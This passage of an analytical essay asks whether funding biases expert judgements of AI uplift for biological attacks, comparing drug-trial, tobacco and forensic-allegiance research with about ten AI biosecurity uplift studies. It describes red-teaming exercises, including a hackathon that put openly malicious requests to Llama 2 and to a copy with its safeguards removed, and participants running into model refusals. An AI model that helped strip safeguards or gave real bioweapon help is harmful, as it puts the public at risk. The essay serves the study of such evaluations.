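Some biologists have since gone further than the designers did in 2024. In 2025, scientists marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference with a meeting that produced 27 appeals on how to govern biotechnology, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. At the original conference, researchers agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. They had already voluntarily paused some of their own experiments, although the techniques had harmed nobody. Critics have called Asilomar a way to keep the government from writing stricter rules, but its participants did lose some research time.

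Protein designers and policy experts had held a separate workshop that January. Their recommendations, published as *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, again relied on better DNA screening. The larger change came a year later, when *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed controls on some of the data used to train biological models. It would sort data into five levels by risk. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers endorsed the approach, which would keep most biological data open and protect only a narrow band.

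Michael Imperiale, one of the authors, is a virologist who had also signed the 2023 commentary and had defended gain-of-function research for years. His support is good evidence against the idea that virologists always oppose limits on their field. But it is less of a reversal than it looks, because he had already accepted special checks on the riskiest experiments, and most of the new burden would fall on people who train AI models. In August 2020, he and another defender, Arturo Casadevall, had also conceded that the pandemic proved their opponents right about how unprepared the world was.

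Some developers have restricted their models before any rule required it. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model that can design new genomes, left out data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. This made the model less useful for some research, so it is better evidence of concern than signing a list of principles. Euronews (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu, another of the proposal's authors, as saying that developers had to make their "best guess" about which data were dangerous because they had no expert guidance.

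In August 2026 researchers published the first AI-designed viruses, which infect only bacteria, and called in the same paper for more effective biosecurity. They had an obvious interest in presenting their work as safe, and could have left that request out. But the safeguards were largely voluntary, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology safeguards, told the magazine that the field was "running on a lot of goodwill". Voluntary restraint by some researchers doesn't show what a less careful laboratory would do, and it may also weaken the case for a law that would bind everyone.

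### Skills that a chatbot might replace

The other motive is an expert's own standing. If laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, years of training remain valuable however good chatbots become. A virologist who says that novices would fail in the lab also implies that virologists are hard to replace. The argument suits scientists who want to publish freely too, because releasing a method or a model seems less dangerous if few people have the skill to use it.

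Kahn and Nickels accuse virologists of protecting their research, not the prestige of their laboratory skills. A reader can infer the charge about status from the incentives, but it needs more support than that. It isn't even clear which claim would serve a virologist's interest. If only trained people can make a dangerous virus, they are the ones to watch, and laboratories working with some pathogens already have to run background checks on their staff. A virologist worried about surveillance might prefer to say that anybody could make one.

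Protein designers also have a professional reason to praise AI, because they need funders and drug companies to believe that their tools are powerful. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities useful in medicine are often the ones that could do harm, but they wanted policy to reflect how hard it is to produce and weaponise a biological agent. They concluded that chatbots such as GPT-4 were unlikely to make much difference to a knowledgeable or determined attacker, citing an exercise in which GPT-4's instructions for using Rosetta software to design a drug mostly repeated existing tutorials and contained mistakes.

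They qualified that conclusion in a way that people guarding their status probably wouldn't, writing that chatbots might increase the number of potential attackers by running design tools for people who lack the technical skill. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models. The claim about tacit knowledge is easier to test than the motives behind it, because laboratory trials with novices can test it regardless of what virologists hope to find.

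In computer security, the equivalent claim is that AI finds only easy flaws and that a difficult break-in still needs a skilled person. A penetration tester who makes this claim may earn a living that depends on its being true. In *Mythical Threats*, Lusthaus (2026) describes sceptical experts dismissing the news about Anthropic's Mythos model as a "nothingburger". He remarks that AI companies are naturally among the enthusiasts, but he introduces the sceptics through their arguments, without mentioning any fear for their jobs. Here too, the accusation has to be inferred from what testers do for a living.

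The inference that security testers dismiss the risk to protect their jobs is weak, because a tester can use AI to examine more systems in a day, and a frightened customer is more likely to order a test. Testers who do routine checks for a fixed fee probably have the most to lose. If job fears drive the dismissals, these testers should remain unimpressed even after trying the latest models, whereas dismissals that come from experience should fade among both routine testers and specialists as the models improve.

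"Easy" can also mean different things. A flaw may be simple once someone points it out but go unnoticed for years, as the 27-year-old one that Mythos found in OpenBSD did. Another may be hard to find but of little use to an attacker. A tester who says that AI finds only easy flaws might be right about exploitation and wrong about discovery, so it helps to establish which they mean before considering their motives.

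The best reply to the suspicion that experts play the risk down to protect their jobs is that people who do the work know its obstacles. METR's 2025 trial of software developers fits neither view well. AI threatened the value of those developers' skills as much as anyone's, and fear for their jobs would more likely have led them to underestimate how much it was helping them. They overestimated it instead, despite their experience.

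## What other fields show about money, allegiance and expert judgement

All four accusations depend on the assumption that a stake can change what an expert concludes. Researchers who study medicine and the courts have tested it with far more data than anyone has on AI uplift. Their results mostly support the assumption, but the size of the effect varies widely, and it is often unclear whether money changed experts' minds or went to experts who already agreed with the funder.

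### Drug trials and their sponsors

The largest body of evidence concerns drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

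Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that the product worked, the first ratio would mean that about 64 percent of the company studies did. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. In six of the papers, they could also check whether a study's conclusions matched its results, and the two matched less often in company studies (ratio 0.83).

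Careless methods don't explain the difference, because company studies randomised patients and followed them up about as well as other studies, and were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). A sponsor can get a favourable result by choosing an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another product from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be technically faultless and still leave out the rival drug that doctors want to know about. Uplift studies have a similar weakness, because whoever designs one decides what the control group may use.

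Bias may not explain all of the difference. A company that has seen early results can save its money for trials of its most promising drugs, and those trials would succeed more often even without bias. The review's evidence is also weakest on harm, which is the subject of every claim about uplift. Only four papers compared findings on side effects, and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so company studies might report harm much less or much more often than others.

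The effect looks larger in nutrition. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer paid for the study than when no company did. Among the studies that tested an intervention, none of the 16 with only industry funding reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. Regulators scrutinise drug trials more closely than studies of fruit juice, which may be one reason for the larger gap.

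### Reviews of passive smoking

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Unlike drug trials, which produce new data, review articles interpret existing research, which is closer to what most experts do when they comment on uplift. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with only 10 of the other 75.

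BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to conclude that there was no harm. The 88 is an odds ratio, adjusted for article quality and other factors, with a confidence interval from about 16 to 477. Among authors with ties, 94 percent found no harm, compared with 13 percent of the others, so the conclusion was about seven times as common among authors with ties, even though both groups had access to the same literature.

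Tobacco money may not have changed anyone's opinion, since the industry chose whom to support and could have found 29 scientists who already doubted the danger. Nearly all research on funding has this weakness, including the tobacco history that critics cite against AI companies. To tell whether money changes opinions or goes to people who already hold them, someone has to decide at random who works for whom.

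### An experiment on hired experts

The forensic psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini first noticed in real trials of sex offenders that experts hired by the prosecution scored the same offenders as more dangerous than experts hired by the defence did, although both used the same tests. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that the lawyers might have picked experts who already favoured their side (a selection effect), or the experts might have begun to favour that side after being hired (an allegiance effect).

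Suppose 60 of 100 experts are naturally harsh scorers. If lawyers choose, the prosecution may hire most of the 60, and the two sides' scores will differ even though nobody has changed their mind. If a coin toss decides, about 30 harsh scorers will end up on each side and their harshness will cancel out. Any remaining gap must come from luck or from something that happened after the toss.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score case files for *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). The experts attended two days of training on two standard tests, then returned some weeks later for what they believed was a real consultation, which paid up to $400 for the day. A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes. He told some that he worked for the prosecution and that the offenders it brought to trial were more likely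 than others to reoffend. He told the rest that he worked for the defence and that not every sex offender posed a high risk. He also hinted at more work to come. Everyone then scored the same files. Four people guessed that the job was fake, and the researchers discarded their data, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013).

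The gap appeared again on the Psychopathy Checklist, where experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the three main cases about three points higher on average, out of a maximum of 40. Scorers on this test have to judge things such as whether someone is superficially charming. The other test, the Static-99R, leaves less to the scorer's discretion, and the difference there was statistically significant in only one case out of four.

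Across the cases and tests, the effect was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if allegiance had no effect. This is a large effect, but you still couldn't predict an expert's score well from the side that hired them.

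Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports a more dramatic comparison, in which the researchers matched every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29 percent of these pairs, the prosecution expert's score on the checklist was more than six points higher. The test's normal margin of error would produce such a gap in less than 3 percent of pairs. But the comparison overstates the effect of allegiance, because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. On one file, the prosecution experts' scores ran from about 12 to 35. If the scores on each side had a standard deviation of four points, about 14 percent of pairs would show such a gap with no allegiance at all, and about 30 percent would if allegiance put the prosecution's average three points above the defence's. On those assumptions, allegiance roughly doubled the number of large gaps.

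Experience, speciality and attitudes to sex offenders did not distinguish the experts who drifted from those who didn't, and the drift was not due to a few extreme individuals. In follow-up surveys described on Grantome, a database of research grants, all the experts agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were fairly free of it. Publicly employed experts suspected private practitioners, and older clinicians suspected younger ones. Each camp in the uplift debate also sees the other's stake more clearly than its own, which we would expect whether or not either camp's accusation is right.

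Both groups earned the same fee, so the experiment didn't test whether more money produces more bias. The experts might have responded to loyalty, the hope of future work or what the lawyer told them. No group worked for a neutral client, so the three-point gap could come from bias on one side or both. The researchers argue that the pull is stronger in real cases, where experts may deal with a lawyer for months. That is plausible, but experts in real cases also face cross-examination.

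### Selection, and later attempts to find allegiance

Selection may also play a part, even where allegiance exists. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. About two thirds would work for any of the defence, the prosecution or the court. Eighteen would refuse only the prosecution, and nobody would refuse only the defence. These 18 opposed the death penalty most strongly, and the 42 who would refuse all such work opposed it more than those who would work for any party. A court that hears only from willing experts will therefore hear from a group less opposed to the death penalty than the profession as a whole.

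Biosecurity grants could select researchers in the same way. However, the psychologists only reported what they would do, and most said they would work for anyone.

Later experiments on allegiance have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a witness statement was credible. They randomly assigned each participant to work for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Participants working for the alleged victim's lawyer rated the statement about 27 out of 100 on average and those working for the defence about 20, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.060). The evidence participants called most important also differed by side, and this difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

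Allegiance had almost the same size of effect on which evidence experts picked as on their verdicts, but the two results fell on either side of the usual significance threshold. These figures therefore don't establish that allegiance affects only the choice of evidence. Otzipka and Volbert had also planned for 206 participants but couldn't find enough qualified people. They describe two earlier projects that used the same letters from fictional clients, only one of which produced allegiance. Their own participants received a voucher worth €5 or €7 and had no prospect of further work, so they had much less reason to please a client than Murrie's experts did.

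Otzipka and Volbert also tested a structured method, originally designed for intelligence analysts, in which people list competing explanations and mark which evidence counts against each. It didn't measurably reduce the bias. Other research suggests that the quality of the evidence matters more. The experiment summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* found that allegiance may be more likely when the evidence is not blatantly flawed, so the title is misleading. Experts on both sides could see when an interview with a witness was obviously bad.

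### Motivated reasoning and different starting points

Few of Murrie's experts can have thought they were cheating. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) suggests how honest people can reach the conclusion that suits them. A person who wants a particular answer searches their memory for facts and rules that support it, and combines them into a case that they think would persuade a neutral observer. They feel objective because the reasons are real, and they don't notice that they would have remembered other facts if they had wanted a different answer. For example, someone who hopes to do well at university may recall more past successes than failures.

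Kunda also argues that people believe what they want only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable to them, and that strong contrary evidence often forces them to give in. People reason more carefully when they expect to have to defend their judgement to others. In the experiments she reviews, this helped only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the information, not if they found out afterwards, just before answering. An uplift researcher who commits to an interpretation before the data arrive should therefore benefit more than one who faces tough reviewers at the end. But accountability sometimes makes judgement worse, for instance by leading people to give weight to irrelevant details.

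Critics have argued since the 1970s that many supposed cases of motivated reasoning can be explained without a motive. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) applies a modern version of this objection to experiments on politics. In a common design, researchers describe the same study to all participants, but tell half that it reached a conclusion they like and the other half that it reached one they dislike. Participants usually rate the study as worse when they dislike its conclusion. But changing the conclusion also changes how well the study fits what participants already believed, and an unbiased reader should take that into account.

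Experts with no stake in a study's result can still disagree about its quality because they started with different beliefs. Suppose two experts read a study that reports uplift. Beforehand, one thought there was an 80 percent chance of uplift and the other thought 20 percent. Both know that half of such studies are sound and always get the right answer, while the other half are so flawed that their answer is a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, the first expert should now put the chance that the study is sound at 62 percent, and the second at only 29 percent.

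Both experts should still become more confident in uplift, the first going from 80 to 92 percent and the second from 20 to 43. So it isn't suspicious for a sceptic to doubt an alarming study more than a believer does. It would be more suspicious if the sceptic gave the study some chance of being right but didn't change their estimate at all, or if a believer responded to a null result in the same way.

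Murrie's experiment mostly avoids this objection because the experts were randomly assigned to sides, so the two groups should have started with similar beliefs. But the lawyer's talk could have changed those beliefs by giving the experts information as well as a motive. An expert who heard that the prosecution selects especially dangerous offenders might reasonably have expected a dangerous one and read the file with that in mind. Similarly, people who join an AI company or a biosecurity nonprofit hear colleagues' arguments and sometimes confidential evidence. If their opinions then change, the cause could be the salary or what they have learned.

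### When advisers disclose their interests

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to declare it, but three quarters of the passive smoking reviews didn't disclose their funding. Disclosure in AI research also has gaps. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. They found that 28 percent had at least one author from a company, and that the share was above a third in 2024. The field's main association didn't require authors to declare conflicts. The study counted ties and did not test whether company authors reported different findings from other authors.

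Disclosure can also backfire. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), which Hagendorff and Meding cite, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they also had to disclose this incentive. Guessers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but by less than the advisers had added. Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once people had been warned, or they may have raised their figures because they expected a discount.

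The finding has not held everywhere. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) ran a different advice game and summed up the result in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers avoid the conflict altogether. Advisers who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it, and so gave less biased advice. Disclosure may therefore help more with evaluators, who can turn down a developer's gift, than with company scientists, who would have to leave their jobs to give up their salaries.

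### What carries over to AI uplift

The forensic experiment is the closest parallel to evaluators paid by a developer. It suggests that even a brief relationship with a client can shift an honest expert's judgement, and that the shift is larger where the scoring leaves more room for judgement. The number of novices who finish a laboratory task is fairly hard to distort, but an expert has much more freedom in deciding whether that number means a model is dangerous. If uplift research resembles the drug trials, readers should be more wary of a report's conclusions than of its results, and should check that the two agree.

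A version of the experiment for AI would be cheap. The entire grant for the forensic project was $125,622, less than many of the biosecurity grants that critics have criticized. Researchers could give biosecurity analysts the same uplift results, tell half of them that the client was an AI developer and the other half that it was a foundation worried about pandemics, and compare their ratings of the danger.

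The evidence on sponsorship applies less well to philanthropy. A drug company earns money when its product looks good, whereas Open Philanthropy sells nothing and earns nothing if a study finds uplift. The Cochrane review would have counted a trial funded entirely by a charitable foundation among those with other sources of funding, so it doesn't show whether foundations bias research. Foundation staff can still care about being right, and grantees about having their grants renewed, but nobody has studied those motives on the scale of 8,000 trials.

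Research on how funding affects the choice of questions is more relevant to a foundation. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of research projects sponsored by food companies. Forty percent of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and only 10 percent looked at highly processed food. Each project might have been honest, but together they directed attention away from the sponsors' products. Lentzos made a similar complaint about biosecurity, though a foundation that steers research towards pandemics has no product to protect.

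Researchers can also test claims about drugs in a way that they can't test forecasts of catastrophe. If a company exaggerates how well a drug works, another team can run a new trial and find out within a few years. Nobody can rerun the next decade to see how often AI leads to an engineered pandemic, and a decade without one would be compatible with almost any small probability. Experts should therefore have more room for motivated reasoning about the chance of an attack than about the result of a trial, whether their estimates are low or high.

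The uplift literature is also too small for the same kind of analysis. Suppose the sponsorship effect were as large as the one in drug trials, with half of independent studies and 64 percent of company studies favouring the sponsor. A researcher would need about 210 studies of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Paskov and colleagues' interviews covered 16 uplift studies. Only a much larger effect, such as the one in the passive smoking reviews, would be detectable in a sample of that size.

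## Whether the findings of uplift studies follow their funders

Most of the public argument over uplift relies on about ten biological studies, few enough to compare each finding with its funding source.

### The studies and who paid for them

The two earliest studies came from a group that included Kevin Esvelt of MIT. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) gave non-scientists an hour with chatbots. This is the student exercise that 1a3orn criticised. A few months later, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) ran a hackathon in which people put openly malicious requests to Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and to a copy with its safeguards removed. Neither study had a control group.

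Two controlled studies appeared in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a plan within seven weeks. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet and eight also had a chatbot. Eight experts scored the plans for feasibility. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students did written tasks with or without GPT-4.

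Two later trials took place in a laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The other was the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, with 153 novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested only computer-based work, giving 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Anthropic has also run trials of its own models and reports them in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

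Among the funders, the Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI developers, and Scale AI sells data and testing to such developers. For the two 2023 exercises, the table lists the tie that 1a3orn traced.

| Study | Money and ties | Model | Participants | Control group | Result | How the researchers framed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | Open Philanthropy funded SecureBio, which employed two of the authors | Public chatbots | Three small groups of students | None | No measure of uplift | Pandemic agents will become widely accessible |
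| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Open Philanthropy funded SecureBio | Llama 2 (Meta) and an altered copy | Hackathon participants | None | No measure of uplift | Future open-weight models will spread the ability to get such agents |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | RAND's donors and operating income | Two unnamed chatbots, supplied by AI companies | 12 teams of three | Internet only | 0.22 points lower with AI on a 9-point scale (p = 0.64) | Attack planning is beyond current models |
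| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet only | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, not significant | "At most a mild uplift" |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025 | Los Alamos research funds | o1 (OpenAI) | 10 employees | Internet only | 4 of 5 finished with AI, 3 of 5 without | Consistent with uplift, but too small to tell |
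| Anthropic, novices, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 | Very small groups | No AI | Notable uplift | A reason for stricter safeguards |
| Anthropic, experts, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Biologists with doctoral-level training | Internet only | 1.97-fold | Uplift, in a safety report on its own model |
| Anthropic, experts, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 33 biologists with doctoral-level training | Internet only | Average score 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without | Significant uplift, but no fully viable plan |
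| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models | 153 novices | Internet only | 5.2 percent finished with AI, 6.6 without; pooled estimate 1.42-fold (0.74 to 2.62) | No substantial gain in completion, a modest benefit overall |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | No funder named in the acknowledgements; authors mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models, among others | 57 novices | Internet only | Odds of a right answer 4.16 times higher (2.63 to 6.87) | "4.16 × more accurate" |

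### What the charges predict

If philanthropic money biases findings, as critics charge, studies with ties to Open Philanthropy should report uplift. Developers' studies should report no uplift if companies play down the risk, but a lot if fear of AI helps them sell their products. These last two predictions conflict, so each needs a separate check.

RAND's result clearly contradicts the philanthropic version of the claim that findings follow funders. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a further $10.5 million that October. RAND's newsletter about the study, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, is dated 25 January 2024, so the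 finding of no significant difference was public within about three months of the larger gift.

Open Philanthropy, however, left the gifts to the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and did not give them as payment for this study. Mouton and colleagues attribute their funding to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" without naming a donor. They also thank Matheny for stressing the importance of research on AI and biological risk. The funder's concerns may therefore have helped lead RAND to study the question, though they didn't determine the result.

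The two exercises from 2023 fit the charge better, since both had ties to Open Philanthropy and both ended in a warning. But in a small controlled test that Esvelt ran in 2025, trained biologists with AI did slightly worse than the comparison group at predicting the consequences of an unfamiliar biological threat, though the difference was not significant. He published that result too, which counts against the idea that his group was producing alarming findings on demand.

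The trial by Hong and colleagues had funders with opposed interests, an industry association and a biosecurity nonprofit. Its researchers had some reason to expect uplift. One of them wrote in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, though this left open whether a novice could use such help. When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of people without AI and 40.4 percent of those with it would complete the core sequence. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The team reported that 6.6 percent of people without AI and 5.2 percent of those with it completed the sequence.

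OpenAI's inconclusive result in 2024 fits the accusation that AI developers play down the risk, but Anthropic's results contradict it. Zhang and colleagues note that uplift in Anthropic's novice trials contributed to a stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4, which a company trying to hide uplift would be very unlikely to adopt voluntarily. NTI's *Risky Business* describes how OpenAI later classed ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, meaning that it might meaningfully help novices do harm. This classification was not a trial result, but it also went against the company's supposed interest in playing down the risk.

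The Los Alamos researchers had no product to protect, but they disclose that OpenAI gave them technical help and access to its models. They recommend one or more large-scale experiments, possibly run by a consortium. Nearly every pilot study ends by recommending larger experiments, but the recommendation would also benefit a laboratory that could run them.

### The question and the design

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends using tasks that few or no people in the control group can complete. If such tasks are hard to find, it suggests adding obstacles such as time limits or mislabelled samples. This is statistically sound because AI can't raise a success rate that is already near 100 percent. But obstacles chosen because the internet is little help with them will produce a larger uplift than the average step in a real project. A funder who wanted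 an alarming result could get one this way without anyone cheating.

The opposite problem occurs when hardly anyone succeeds, with or without AI. No plan in the RAND exercise reached the "satisfactory" range. The trial by Hong and colleagues had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished. Someone who wanted a null result could choose a task this hard on purpose. That is unlikely in this trial, because Hong's team had forecast that far more people would finish.

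Walsh (2024) points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that researchers also choose whether to give every participant the same specific scenario. If they do, one or two people can grade 100 responses. RAND let its teams decide how to pursue their goals, which makes the findings more general, but it needed a panel to judge 15 different plans. A study that uses one scenario can therefore include many more participants, but whoever picks the scenario has more influence over the result.

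Zhang and colleagues made some choices that favoured finding uplift and others that worked against it. For the longest task, they gave both groups of novices a key scientific paper, so the control group no longer had to find it. That task was the only one of the eight sets on which AI didn't help (0.534 with AI, 0.582 without, not a significant difference). Six of the other seven sets depend on the same ten novices, who alternated between working with and without AI. That is a small sample, however many questions they answered.

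Funders also had some formal influence over the largest trial. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the industry, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, each had one of the ten seats on its advisory board. The board advised on the design and authorised publication, although the funders had no authority over how the team designed or ran the trial. In principle, the board could have blocked an inconvenient result, but it is hard to think of one that both funders would have wanted to suppress.

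### The results

Some of these teams protected their measurements from bias better than others. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance and had an independent statistician assign participants at random. Staff assessed the samples without knowing who had used AI. The team lowered one success threshold after the study had ended, but before anyone analyzing the data knew which group was which.

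RAND's outcome involved much more judgement. Its experts scored each plan, discussed their disagreements and then scored it again. The discussions lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the 0.22-point difference between teams with and without AI. A slight leaning among the experts could have produced or hidden a difference that small, though this doesn't mean that the panel favoured one side.

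Anthropic reports its trials in its own documents, so it controls how much outsiders learn about them. Unpublished trials are also a problem, because there are so few published studies that even two or three more results could considerably change the overall pattern.

The best evidence on whether ties decide results comes from two studies published within days of each other in February 2026, one by Hong and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues. Both tested novices with models from around the middle of 2025. Jasper Götting of SecureBio co-wrote the Zhang paper and sat on the three-person committee that decided, without knowing who had used AI, which participants in the Hong trial had attended enough sessions. Hong and colleagues also thank two more of Zhang's coauthors for their help. A bias from the SecureBio connection should have pushed both results in the same direction, but one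 trial found no significant effect on its main measure and the other found a large one.

### The summaries

Most of what looks like bias in these papers is in the abstracts and headlines, and it doesn't consistently favour the funder. The conclusions of the two 2023 exercises went furthest beyond their evidence. Soice and colleagues based their warning on an hour of student work without a laboratory, but extended it "even to people with little or no laboratory training". Gopal and colleagues ran a hackathon with one generation of one company's model, Llama 2, then drew a conclusion about future models "no matter how robustly safeguarded". That conclusion may be right, but the hackathon couldn't establish it.

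RAND overstated its findings in the direction of reassurance, although critics accuse it of being paid to worry. Mouton and colleagues' first key finding is that planning a biological attack is beyond the models' abilities. But their published scores give a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of AI of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, and the upper end would be a noticeable improvement on the internet-only average of 3.5. They also write that 36 biological attacks out of 209,706 terrorist attacks make up 0.0001 percent, when the correct figure is about 0.017 percent. They probably confused a fraction with a percentage, but the error makes such attacks look more than 100 times rarer than they were.

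RAND's exercise could also be summarized in an alarming way. Walsh notes that an extra team with long experience of chatbots scored almost double the average of the corresponding teams. But no equally skilled team worked without AI, and fewer experts scored the extra team's plan, without the discussions that had lowered the other teams' marks. After reviewing the team's records, Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of published research.

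OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and, in the next sentence, that the effect was not large enough to be conclusive. These statements don't fit together well, because a trial too small to establish that an effect exists is usually also too small to show that the effect is at most mild. By writing "at most", OpenAI presented the trial's best estimate as an upper limit, which is the reading that suits the company.

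According to the text of the Los Alamos pilot, four people with AI and three without it completed the task. The researchers had defined success as detecting the intended protein, and by that definition the numbers were three and two, so the AI group was ahead by one person either way. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it finished, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

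Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that AI did not substantially increase completion but was "associated with a modest performance benefit". There were too few successes to support the first claim so firmly. The second depends on a pooled analysis, planned after they had seen the results, that puts the probability of any benefit at 85.5 percent. In their discussion, they write that AI improved performance at growing cells. Among all participants, that result just missed significance even in a one-sided test for improvement (68.8 against 55.3 percent, p = 0.059), though it was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

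Active Site, which ran the trial, leans slightly more towards uplift in its own summary. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the null result first and then a "positive trend", with the AI group ahead on 16 of 17 measures. The paper reports that group ahead on 21 of 22 steps. The results in each count are not independent, because the steps follow one another, and someone who gets past an early step has a better chance of being counted at all the later ones.

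Zhang and colleagues exaggerate the effect in several ways in their summary, though it is large. They write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Without AI, novices were right about 5 percent of the time, or odds of 5 to 95, which is 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or about 18 percent accuracy. Novices with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as those without it, and they still got more than four answers in five wrong.

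They also report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes, a difference the abstract doesn't mention. Experts given the same time as the novices might have done better, and without that test nobody can say how much of the novices' lead came from AI.

The claim about safeguards is weaker still. According to the abstract, 89.6 percent of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information, but this figure is the share of cases in which an AI system searched participants' notes for signs of such difficulty and found none. People who never mentioned safeguards may have had no trouble with them, or may not have thought to write about them. The percentage also corresponds to 69 out of 77, although the study had only 57 participants,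 so it probably counts some of them more than once. The same search labelled 22 percent of the control group as having met a refusal from an AI model, although that group was supposed to be working without one.

Scale AI's website summary of the paper by Zhang and colleagues mentions novices outperforming "even experts" and a narrower barrier to expert-level knowledge. Scale AI sells testing to AI developers, so it benefits if people think testing matters. However, most of the exaggeration was already in the paper's abstract.

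A developer can also present a model's laboratory ability as good news. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a common laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient, and describes faster science as one of the most valuable things AI can offer. This was a model test, not an uplift study, but a biosecurity analyst could have cited the same number in a warning.

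### Eight trials in a two-by-two table

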